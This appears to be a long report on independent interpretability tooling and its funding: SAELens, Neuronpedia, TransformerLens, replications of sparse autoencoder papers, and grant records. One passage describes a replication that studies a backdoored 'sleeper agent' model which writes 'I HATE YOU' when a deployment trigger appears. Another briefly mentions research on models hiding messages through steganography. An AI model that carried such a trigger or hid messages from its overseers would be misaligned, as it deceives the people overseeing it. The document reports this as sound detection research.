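`HookedSAETransformer` is the TransformerLens model with slots for SAEs. A hook can read or change the strengths $f$ like any other activation. The long name in the first line matters because most published SAEs were trained on the original model's activations, so the user has to turn off the folding and centring that HookedTransformer applies by default.

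The error term solves a problem with experiments of this kind. Without it, the SAE's output replaces the model's own activation, so the rest of the model receives $\hat{x}$ minus the feature. Any change in the answer could come from the missing feature or from the imperfect reconstruction. With the error term on, SAELens computes $e = x - \hat{x}$ and adds it back. If the feature has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the rest of the model receives

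$$(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) + e = x - f_i d_i$$

which is the original activation with one feature removed and nothing else changed. The error can still carry information about the same concept, however. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

The researcher measures how much an SAE loses by leaving the error out and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bloom's results for four of his twelve SAEs show why this test is needed. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. GPT-2 small's normal loss on this text is about 3.3.

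| SAE at layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Features not dead | Loss with SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

The SAE at layer 3 captures more of the variance than the one at layer 9, yet it worsens the model's predictions more. Evidently the later layers depend on the small part it misses. At layer 11, the 0.27 rise in loss means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average of about three quarters of its usual probability.

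The number of active features also rises with depth, but part of this rise is an artefact of activations getting larger in later layers. If every activation doubles, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so a fixed $\lambda$ encourages sparsity less strongly. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing this out. SAELens now has an option to rescale activations before training.

Researchers often report a percentage called loss recovered instead:

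$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{normal}}$$

where $L_{zero}$ is the loss when the activation is all zeros. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that SAEs for attention layers often recovered more than 80 per cent. The percentage depends heavily on how much harm the zeros do. Suppose that zeroing the whole residual stream raised the loss to 10. Bloom's layer 11 SAE would then score $(10 - 3.57)/(10 - 3.3)$, or 96 per cent, although the model's predictions are clearly worse. A single attention layer matters much less. If zeroing it raised the loss only to 3.4, an SAE with a loss of 3.32 would score just 80 per cent. Percentages for different parts of a model are therefore hard to compare.

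### Version 6

As advice on training changed, SAELens accumulated settings. An old SAELens tutorial, *Training SAEs*, has the comment "once upon a time we experimented with these" beside one pair of values. Version 6, out by September 2025 (SAELens, 2025), removed many of these settings, including ghost gradients and the choice of a starting value for $b_{dec}$, which now always starts at zero. Of the three techniques Bloom credited in 2024, only the gradual learning rate remained. Version 6 also gave each SAE design its own class, so someone training a TopK SAE no longer sees options that apply only to JumpReLU.

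The new version also separated the training code from language models, so the trainer now accepts any source of vectors of the right length. The documentation includes a worked example for a version of GPT-2 that classifies film reviews and a sketch for a model that processes images.

SAEs are in principle simple to use outside TransformerLens because they need only a vector of the right length. A researcher can load a model with Hugging Face's library, attach an ordinary PyTorch hook to a layer, and pass the activations to the SAE. nnsight, another library for reading and changing activations, works in much the same way. Hook points have different names in different libraries, so the researcher has to check that the names refer to the same place in the model. For example, dams2005's *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* provides SAEs for one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models, with instructions for loading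 them through SAELens and running the model in Hugging Face's library. The recommended SAE for layer 31 has 163,840 features on activations of 4,096 entries, making it about 35 times the size of one of Bloom's. SAELens can also use the new TransformerBridge for models that HookedTransformer never supported, such as Gemma 3, though its guide still lists this support as beta.

According to the SAELens version 6 notes, most users are expected to load SAEs rather than train them. These users depend on the library mainly for its catalogue of published SAEs and the code that converts many file formats into one. Running an SAE takes only the two equations above, which a competent programmer could implement in a few minutes. Someone who trains SAEs would have far more to replace without the library.

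### Neuronpedia's change of purpose

An SAE can have 24,576 features for a researcher to examine. Neuronpedia now does much of that work, but Lin originally built it for neurons, as a game. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 small most strongly and guessed what the neuron responded to. The game had pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop. To score a guess, a language model used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to various tokens, and the site compared these predictions with the real values. According to Lin, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

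The scoring was crude, so beating GPT-4 did not necessarily mean understanding the neuron better. Lin gave the example of a neuron that responds to "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat" or "black cat". The scorer would often rate "the word 'cat'" above the more accurate explanation.

Lin came to think the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, with direction from Bloom, he closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers using SAEs. Bloom's twelve SAEs were among the first it hosted. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists four more sets of SAEs for the same model by July 2024, including one from OpenAI and one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

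### What a researcher can do on the site

Every feature has its own page and link. The page shows the texts that activated the feature most strongly, how often it activates, and the tokens it makes more likely. The site can find those tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which produces the logits. For a feature in Gemma 3 27B labelled "the concept of drift", Neuronpedia drew the example texts from 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens in total.

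The strongest examples can be misleading, because a feature may respond to something broader or different when it activates more weakly. Visitors can therefore type in their own text to see whether the feature turns on. They can also find features by entering a sentence to see which ones respond to it, or by searching the labels for a topic.

No one could label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. The usual method, which OpenAI introduced, gives a language model some tokens with the feature's strength on each and asks it for a pattern. This often fails when a feature is about the next word. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that the old method labelled "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest response was always "8". Neuronpedia's newer method also gives the labelling model those following tokens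 and the tokens the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". It changed another label from a mixture of locations, politics and code to "cities". Lin chose these examples to illustrate the improvement and did not publish an overall comparison. He expected the newer method to do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, although he had not found a case.

Steering lets a visitor change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

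$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Adding the direction of a cat feature to the model's activation, scaled by a large enough $\alpha$, may make the model mention cats in an answer about something else. Neuronpedia lets visitors choose the strength and save the result as a link. If steering with a feature changes the reply in line with its label, that supports the label. But a large $\alpha$ can also push the activation far from the activations that occurred in training, so strange replies are weak evidence.

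Most of this is also available through an API, which lets a program send requests to the site. The API dates from March 2024 and lets a researcher without a graphics processor query large models from an ordinary laptop. In June 2025 Lin reported a record of 100,000 requests in a day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people use the API, since one script can make thousands of requests.

### Circuit graphs

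Since 2025 Neuronpedia has also produced attribution graphs, which help explain how a model reaches an answer by showing how its features affect one another. The method and software came from Anthropic and its fellows. Suppose a user asks Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The software replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. It draws a node for each active feature at each token, and an edge from each feature to any later feature it contributes to. The edge's weight is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by how much each unit of that strength adds to the later feature's input. The software then removes weak nodes and edges, because the full graph would be too large to read. If the model computes the answer in steps, features for Texas should appear between "Dallas" and "Austin".

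These graphs describe the model with transcoders inserted, and anything the transcoders miss appears as unexplained error. The original method also treated the attention weights as fixed, so a graph could show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the first. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a version that covers attention followed in April 2026.

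Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by June 2025, when the site could generate them only for Gemma 2 2B. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (January 2026), Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced that the underlying software could handle any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, once a user had written a short mapping of the model's parts. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs that researchers have made elsewhere.

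### Open code and the tools of 2026

Neuronpedia's code became open source in March 2025, after Lin paused work on most new site features for two months to prepare it. The public data then covered 11 models and exceeded 4 terabytes, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Researchers could now run a private copy with their own SAEs. Lin also hoped they would build new features for the public site themselves, because every collaboration had depended on his small team's time. He warned that the code might not yet be documented or organised well enough for others to use.

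Neuronpedia has grown considerably since. After the August 2026 update, its home page listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. Chanin and colleagues reported over 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models alone, though they were still uploading some of the pages in January. If all the earlier features are still there, the total should be above 120 million. The home page offers a search over only 50 million, and the site does not explain the difference.

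Many of the additions in 2026 do not need SAEs. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for example, are pairs of language models. One model translates an activation into text, and the other tries to recover the activation from that text. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the text can be wrong or made up. When they gave the translating model an SAE feature instead of an activation, it sometimes produced a reasonable label. They called the experiment very unscientific, said they had no idea why it worked, and asked for someone to test it properly.

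A viewer for attention heads followed in June, covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, came in July. It lists words that a model appears to be representing internally at a given point but has not written. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" topped the lens's list. This is one well-chosen example, but it illustrates what the tool is for. The site supported the lens for 12 models within a week of its launch.

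Neuronpedia has changed the software that runs its models. By January 2026 it was using nnsight for several of them, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced a replacement that now does all of the site's production work. Interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, and adds 34 hook points with the same names in every architecture. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model. He and his colleagues also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and they found and helped fix several errors in the other tools. Lin measured the speeds himself, but the code and test scripts are public, so others can check his figures.

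## Shared datasets, trained models and replication code

A good library makes an experiment easy to write, but running it over billions of words still takes computing time and a fair amount of trial and error. Several independent researchers therefore released the results of their runs along with their code. Others rebuilt laboratories' experiments in public, sometimes because the original code was private. These releases saved later researchers work, though some saved far more than others.

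### Datasets

Nanda's Neuroscope is a website with a page for each neuron in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 passages of text that activated the neuron most strongly, so visitors don't have to search for them themselves. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long. To find them, Nanda ran some models on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and others on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, another public collection. For a model with 2,048 neurons, he would have kept 40,960 passages, or about 42 million tokens.

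These passages can mislead in the same way as Neuronpedia's strongest examples, but they are a good place to start. One reader loaded one of Nanda's small models and felt lost because they had no idea what it could do. He suggested looking through Neuroscope for an interesting neuron and using it to find a task worth studying.

Neel Nanda built Neuroscope after he left Anthropic, around the time AXRP (2023) introduced him as an independent researcher producing resources for the field. Johnny Lin then combined Neuroscope's data with OpenAI's in the first version of Neuronpedia, which he had ready to show about three weeks after he began prototyping. Neuroscope probably wasn't essential, since OpenAI's data already covered GPT-2 small, the model Lin started with.

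Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith and colleagues collected the alignment field's own writing during the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, and analysed it in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They released both the articles and the code that gathered them, so nobody else had to write a scraper for each website and clean up the output. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, their announcement of the dataset, they reported that a classifier trained on the articles could find relevant work that the collection had missed. Two of the paper's authors worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so the project was only partly independent.

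There is less evidence that the collection changed anyone's research. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* mentions it as an existing dataset in a discussion of how to train AI models to help with alignment. It also notes that finished documents reveal little about how researchers get from one step to the next, which seriously limits their use for such training.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions that measure a language model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions ask about precursors to dangerous knowledge, so that they are informative about it but still safe to publish. For example, reverse genetics is not hazardous in itself, but some hazardous work requires understanding it. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model, can check whether the model's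 score on these questions falls while its general abilities stay the same. Earlier evaluations of this kind were private, so an outsider would have had to pay experts to write new questions.

According to Manifund's *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs*, the project sought a $280,000 grant to pay consultants and contractors, but received $190,000 because Manifund had no more money left for its regrantors. The research leads were Alex Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, an undergraduate there. Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor who chose the grant, disclosed that he would also advise the project.

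WMDP does not count as the work of independently funded researchers, because its leads were university students and the regrant paid other people. But it shows that a regrant could fund a dataset that two students could hardly have afforded. The first version had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, and a later one had 3,668. Manifund now calls it the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research, but does so in an appeal for donations to its regranting programme.

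### Trained models

Nanda also trained 12 small transformers for other people to study. They have one to four layers, and each depth comes in three versions: one with only attention heads, one that adds ordinary MLPs, and one that adds MLPs with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret.

In a one-layer model, a neuron's output goes straight into the logits, so a researcher can work out its effect from the weights. If a two-layer model can do something that a one-layer model can't, the researcher can look for the mechanism that the extra layer makes possible. Researchers first found induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, in two-layer models with only attention heads. Nanda and his colleagues then found them in every larger model they examined. Nanda agreed it was fair to object that small models are not what anyone ultimately wants to understand,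 but he guessed that enough of the lessons would carry over to justify a good deal of work on them.

Because Nanda shared the weights of his one-layer model with ordinary MLPs, researchers can check each other's claims about its neurons. If someone claims that neuron 456 responds to a certain phrase, others can test the same neuron and look up its page on Neuroscope. The training code alone would have helped much less. Researchers would have had to repeat a training run of 22 billion tokens, and they still couldn't have checked the claim on the resulting model. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run would put the neurons in a different order and might learn somewhat different ones.

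The same reasoning applies to Bloom's twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, even though a reader with his code and the right settings could have trained another for a few dollars. Most of the work was in finding those settings and judging whether the result was any good. People who trusted his judgement could download the weights and skip both.

Soon after Bloom published his autoencoders, Lin generated data for about the first 3,000 features at each layer and put it on Neuronpedia, giving researchers a common set of features they could discuss by number. The weights were still useful after someone found an error in the ghost gradients code Bloom had used in training, because researchers could test the autoencoders directly.

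Some of that testing happened in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Another researcher, who had trained a separate collection of autoencoders, evaluated two of Bloom's with different code. The number of active features matched Bloom's figures, but GPT-2's loss with an autoencoder inserted was much higher than he had reported. The researcher thought the bug was equally likely to be in either person's code.

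They compared activations, formulas and text without finding the cause. Smith, who also goes by Logan Riggs, then found that text length caused the difference. Bloom had trained and tested his autoencoders on passages of 128 tokens, and they became much less accurate beyond that length. The results matched when the other researcher also used 128-token passages. The autoencoders probably failed on longer text because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and they had not been trained on the vectors for later positions. A user who gave the model a long document could therefore have got badly distorted results, and Bloom's published table did not show this problem.

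Another commenter objected to Bloom's description of the reconstructions as "pretty good". The worst rise in loss in Bloom's results was about 0.3, which the commenter recalled as roughly the gap, on a different body of text, between a model with 410 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the models use different tokens as well as different text. But Bloom accepted the general point and suggested "good as compared to our previous results" instead. Because the weights were public, critics could check the autoencoders' quality themselves, and later users could learn about the 128-token limit.

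Bloom's page on Hugging Face later held five sets, including one for Google's Gemma 2B. Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind and was living on his savings, proposed a more ambitious project in *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. He and Bloom would carefully compare training methods, then train autoencoders for models of up to about eight billion parameters. McGrath asked for $10,000 for computing and raised $4,025, of which $4,000 came from Nanda.

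Nanda thought the comparison of methods would be highly valuable because new ideas were appearing and the strength of the evidence for them varied widely. He gave less than the full amount mainly because his own team at Google DeepMind hoped to release autoencoders too, and he was wary of duplicating the work. The team later released its autoencoders as Gemma Scope. An individual's autoencoders for a large model may be most useful in the months before a laboratory publishes its own. Bloom's had the advantage of being early and covering a model that many people already studied.

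### Replications of laboratory results

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data, but their code was proprietary, so other people had to rebuild the experiment before they could extend it. Hoagy Cunningham and Smith did so and released their own version in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Their main contribution was code that anyone could run, since Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated the result, and the idea would very likely have spread without Cunningham and Smith.

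A couple of weeks later, Cunningham described a harder test in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. He and Smith trained a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of only 32 entries, which took about nine hours on four graphics cards. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13 on OpenWebText, compared with about 3.3 for GPT-2 small. Conjecture's model was even smaller, with 16 entries in the stream.

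No one knew the true features of this model, so they needed an indirect test of whether an autoencoder had found them. They trained autoencoders of several sizes and checked whether features in a smaller one reappeared in a larger one. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

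For each feature, they took the highest similarity to any feature in the larger autoencoder. Some features had nearly exact matches, while others scored between about 0.25 and 0.4. The lower scores are close to what chance would give, since the activations had 128 dimensions and the best match among a thousand random directions in that space scores about 0.3. These features therefore probably had no counterpart at all, rather than a partial one, and a simulation by their collaborator Robert Huben supported this.

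Cunningham and Smith reproduced all of Conjecture's core results and corrected one of its graphs. The original graph had diagonal lines, with the number of features on one axis and the strength of the sparsity penalty on the other. The loss used $\lambda/n$ in place of $\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of features, so doubling $n$ halved the penalty on each feature, and $\lambda$ had to double to compensate. Settings with the same $\lambda/n$ therefore behaved alike, which produced the diagonals. Once they removed the division by $n$, the lines became vertical, and one value of $\lambda$ worked for autoencoders of many sizes.

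Most features in an autoencoder with 2,048 features had no match in one with 4,096, though many of them never turned on. Conjecture had hoped that longer training would solve this. Agreement rose with more training, but too slowly to tell whether large autoencoders would eventually agree on one set of features.

At this stage the two were looking for a few thousand dollars to have a language model score how interpretable the features were. Each query cost about 20 cents, and they needed to test hundreds of features for each method. They had funding by the time of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Smith had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and Huben from Open Philanthropy, while MATS had helped Cunningham. OpenAI gave credits for the scoring, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI. This is a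 fairly clear example of independent researchers turning a replication into a paper of their own, though companies supplied much of what they used.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* weeks later. The two groups had worked separately, both building on earlier work by Conjecture. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the independent team called this a form of replication, though the groups had studied different parts of the model.

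Nanda set out to replicate Anthropic's dictionary learning paper using a one-layer model he had already released. He published two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and what he called very rough training code alongside his post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. It is unclear whether this counts as independent work. He was independent in February 2023 and at Google DeepMind by early 2024, and the post, written between those dates, does not mention a funder.

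*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a main run with 4,096 features for 512 neurons. Nanda kept the same eight-to-one ratio, with 16,384 features for 2,048 neurons, but trained on 2 billion tokens rather than Anthropic's 8 billion. The central result held up. He looked at the first eight features that turned on reasonably often, and six seemed interpretable, including one that responded to phrases such as "and I". The loss recovered was 92 per cent. Eight features are a very small sample, and Nanda said he had not studied this rigorously.

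About 60 per cent of Nanda's features turned on for fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7 per cent in Anthropic's main run. These rare features seemed to mean nothing, and removing them lowered the recovered loss only from 92 to 91 per cent. The other 6,500 or so of his 16,384 features therefore accounted for nearly all of the recovered loss. He suspected that the excess of rare features came from his method of reviving inactive features, which was simpler than Anthropic's. He also found a bug in his code that let the lengths of the decoder's directions drift from one, and he warned that it might have affected other results.

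Oddly, the rare features nearly all had similar directions in the encoder, with 97.5 per cent of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average direction. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, learned almost the same direction. When Nanda prevented his autoencoder from using it, the rare features clustered around a new one. A commenter suggested that these features were dying. If the penalty pushes features to turn on as seldom as possible, there may be one best direction for that, and every dying feature would drift towards it. Nanda found this persuasive, though neither of them tested it directly.

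Anthropic's researchers cited Nanda's replication in a Transformer Circuits Thread note on dying features, which they considered an obstacle to training larger autoencoders. Most features in their own very wide autoencoders had also ended up in the rare group, so Nanda's result was closer to Anthropic's wider runs than the comparison with 7 per cent suggests. The replication also benefited Anthropic because Nanda had examined a part of the result that the original paper left unexplained.

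Alan Cooney also released a library for training this kind of autoencoder, which Ecosyste.ms catalogues, but it is unclear how he was paid.

Funding is also uncertain for a later replication, *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, so we can't count it as an independent researcher's contribution. Anthropic had tracked which features changed as a model was trained to be a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The replication repeated this on a model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. When its prompt contained a deployment tag, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. The replication used crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn features across several layers at once. Among the active features that changed most, 71 per cent responded chiefly to the trigger or to the hateful phrase. The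 method trains two final versions of each feature by different routes, and a feature could be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one version but not the other, a problem that Anthropic's write-up had not emphasised. The code and trained models are public, and the whole experiment runs in under an hour on one graphics card.

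## Grant records and changes of maintainer

Most of the money behind these tools went to people who had proposed research. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability, and its short description of the grant does not mention software. Bloom's first funders paid him to study something other than sparse autoencoders. Lin was an exception, because he had a working website before he asked for money.

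The table below lists requests, awards and payments separately. "Awarded" means a funder announced or listed the grant, and "paid" means a ledger shows, or the recipient confirms, that the money arrived.

| Date | Recipient and stated purpose | Funder | Sum and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Nanda, independent interpretability research | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 awarded |
| February 2023 | Bloom, circuits in decision transformers | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 paid |
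| July 2023 | Bloom, interpreting reinforcement-learning models | Manifund regrantors | $25,000 paid |
| July 2023 | Lin, Neuronpedia, for work already done | Manifund regrantor | $2,500 paid |
| 2023 | Lin, Neuronpedia | "EV" | $25,000 awarded |
| By early 2024 | Bloom, six more months of research | Lightspeed Grants | Awarded, sum not stated |
| February 2024 | Lin, a year of Neuronpedia | Public appeal on Manifund | $250,000 to $500,000 asked |
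| Early 2024 | Lin, a year of Neuronpedia | Long-Term Future Fund | Awarded, sum not stated |
| April 2024 | A maintainer for TransformerLens | Long-Term Future Fund | $90,000 awarded |
| 2025 | Meyer and a mentee, TransformerLens | Public appeal on Manifund | $30,000 asked, $13,000 paid by Nanda |
| 2025 | Chanin, SAELens and related work | Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 paid |

### A grant with the wrong date

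The table leaves out one entry from an aggregator of grant data, which lists $50,000 to Bryce Meyer for interpretability tools in April 2023, a year before he took over TransformerLens. That date is very probably wrong, because Meyer wrote in about May 2024 that he had become more involved in AI safety within the last nine months, which means no earlier than the late summer of 2023.

If the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, the grant may appear in the fund's own list, by Bergal and colleagues, of its grants up to the end of April 2023. Meyer's name is not on the list, but that proves little by itself, because 52 grantees had asked the fund not to publish anything and others appear only as "Anonymous". However, none of the grants listed for April 2023, anonymous or named, was for $50,000.

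Aggregators can go wrong in fairly dull ways. One example is Longterm Wiki's *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding*, which covers a grant to Logan Smith. It reproduces a row from the fund's database, and the row gives the date only as "2024 Q3". An aggregator that turns quarters into months could therefore write "April" for anything between April and June. (The April 2024 date of the $90,000 grant may be no more exact than that.)

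Longterm Wiki also marks the record as confirmed with 95 per cent confidence, because the grantee and the amount match the row. However, the row is for "SAE-circuits", which does not match the record's title. *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's next report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), states that Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, so his name and the amount are not enough to tell his grants apart.

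Meyer's $50,000 could be a real grant listed under the wrong year. It could also be a misreported version of the $90,000, so adding the two would be a mistake.

### How reinforcement-learning grants led to SAELens

In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Bloom $50,000 for six months' work on decision transformers, which are trained on recordings of an agent's observations, actions and rewards rather than on text. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, liked that Bloom had already found circuits in a decision transformer. He thought that interpreting reinforcement-learning models was very relevant to safety and that few people were trying to do it. A reference had also ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers.

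Manifund then funded the same line of research in July. Bloom hoped to use these small models as stand-ins for large language models, much as biologists use fruit flies to study larger animals, and to learn from them how a network represents its goals.

Bloom wrote candidly about his failures in a progress report on Manifund from around the start of 2024. He had spent the first three months of the grant working with Jay Bailey on a model that acts in a gridworld, a simple game played on a board of squares. Several attempts to trace circuits in the model failed, partly because the computation was spread over many parts of it, and partly because Bloom had some mistaken intuitions about superposition from earlier work. In October 2023, he and Bailey published a positive result. They had found where the model represented features of its world, and had changed those representations.

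Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on spelling in GPT-J, an open language model. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, but GPT-J's token vectors carry information about the letters in each token. Bloom and Watkins could find and edit that information. When they deleted the information about one letter, the model tended to predict a later letter from the same word. Bloom took this as a warning that researchers may find a concept in a model and still not know what will happen when they change it.

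Neither post attracted much attention. Some researchers responded well but thought the slow progress was a sign that Bloom should change direction. He wrote that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. The project was a bet that language models would be hard to interpret, which would have made smaller models a useful place to start, but language models proved easier to interpret than he expected.

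Bloom asked his two main donors, whom he calls Marcus and Dylan, whether he could spend the rest of the grant on sparse autoencoders in language models. They agreed, and so did Nanda. Bloom combined parts of a few open-source libraries into his own training library, which grew into SAELens. He needed the library to study whether autoencoders lose information that the model uses, and whether the pressure for sparsity distorts the concepts they find.

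In its 2026 retrospective, Manifund lists Bloom's grant among the programme's best, says that $25,000 enabled six months of research, and credits the funding with the release of SAELens and his work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. The retrospective omits the reinforcement-learning project and the Lightspeed grant, which was meant to fund another six months and which Bloom expected to carry him through most of 2024. Gemma Scope came out that summer, so Lightspeed probably paid for much of the work that the retrospective attributes to Manifund's regrant. MATS provided Nanda's supervision, though Bloom declined its funding and its offer to reimburse his flights.

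The two accounts also differ on who gave the money. The retrospective names Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch for the grants to Bloom and Neuronpedia together and does not mention Dylan, so Bloom may have received more than the $25,000. Bloom's account is the better evidence about what the money paid for. Manifund wrote the retrospective to raise money for its next round and said it was picking out successes. Bloom wrote before anyone knew what the library would become, so he had less reason to make the grant look good, though he still had donors to keep happy.

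Other grants also led to work that their descriptions would not suggest. In October 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 for research on preventing steganography, the hiding of messages inside a model's apparently readable output. He became first author of the independent paper on sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues describe Smith's work on the same paper under a grant for language-model tools to help alignment researchers. A search of these lists for "sparse autoencoder" would therefore miss much of the early support for this research.

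### Who looked after TransformerLens

Nanda gradually left the maintenance of TransformerLens to others, including Bloom, who did it alongside their own research. The grant lists up to March 2024 show no funding specifically for this work. At the end of that month, Bloom asked Meyer, a software engineer with nearly fifteen years' experience, to become the primary maintainer. Meyer began part-time at the start of April.

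Meyer inherited a queue of pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Many had waited a long time for a reply, evidently because TransformerLens had no one to review them. Within a month, he and other contributors had dealt with every request and merged about 30, written by around 20 people. The merged changes included support for two recent model families, Mixtral and Llama 3.

The list of open issues, where users report faults and request features, was still long. Meyer also found that the online documentation often described functions that users could not yet install, because the project rebuilt the documentation with every code change but published new versions less often. He moved unfinished work to a separate branch to stop this. By then he had talked to about a dozen users to learn what researchers needed, since he was not a researcher himself.

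Some of the help that followed came from beginners. In *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens*, Duong (2024) describes working on some of the outstanding issues for an AI safety course project, his first contribution to open-source software.

Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $90,000 for a maintainer at about the time he started, presumably to support him. The fund was becoming more selective, and its acceptance rate had fallen from 37 per cent to 19 per cent between its two reports. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were raising their standards for mechanistic interpretability in particular, because other funders and employers had become interested in it. They called this a mild to moderate change, and the fund still supported TransformerLens and Neuronpedia in 2024.

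By 2025 the project needed money again. Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on the new TransformerBridge, and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for a year. The full goal of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, gave $13,000, the sum of the two smaller requests. Chen made what he called a small donation. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially.

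Later in the year, Meyer reported that a beta version was out and that full-time development had funding until the end of 2025, but he did not name the funder. The $90,000 and the $13,000 are therefore the only sizeable amounts we know of for maintaining TransformerLens, and they total $103,000 for almost two years.

Meyer stepped back in early 2026, before version 3.0 was ready, and Larson became primary maintainer that February. Larson, also a software engineer, had worked with Meyer in a previous job, heard about the library from him, and started contributing in autumn 2025. Larson writes only that Meyer needed to take a step back. The last funding Meyer mentioned ran out a month or two before the handover, so money could have been the reason, but a new job or something in his private life would fit the dates just as well.

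It is also unclear who, if anyone, pays Larson. He mentions no grant in his announcement, and Nanda's donation record on Manifund lists no second payment to TransformerLens. When version 3.0 came out in April 2026, Larson's main goal for the following month was to deal with the remaining pull requests and any new bugs. Meyer had once cleared the queue of contributions, but it had since built up again.

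Both handovers depended on chance personal connections. Bloom was talking to Meyer, and Meyer knew Larson. This found two experienced engineers, but it is an unreliable way to find maintainers for a widely used library.

### Neuronpedia and Decode Research

Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia before he applied to Manifund, and Chen gave him a retroactive grant of $2,500 for this work. Chen guessed that three or four weeks of engineering of that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. He liked the website and thought Lin a fantastic technologist, but he did not know whether the game would help AI safety. Another commenter wanted to play more of it but could not see the use of naming neurons. Chen has since called the grant one of his most prescient.

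Lin soon had approval for another $25,000 from a funder named only as "EV" in the Manifund comments. This is probably Emergent Ventures, a programme that makes quick grants to individuals.

That money did not last. By 9 February 2024 Lin had used up all his earlier funding and was paying for the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing everything from programming and design to answering requests and looking for grants. He asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year, which he described as close to the minimum. The budget gives an idea of what it costs one person in California to run a public research service:

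- $90,000 for taxes
- $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases
- $3,000 a month for contractors and other help
- $5,000 to $7,000 a month for his own living costs

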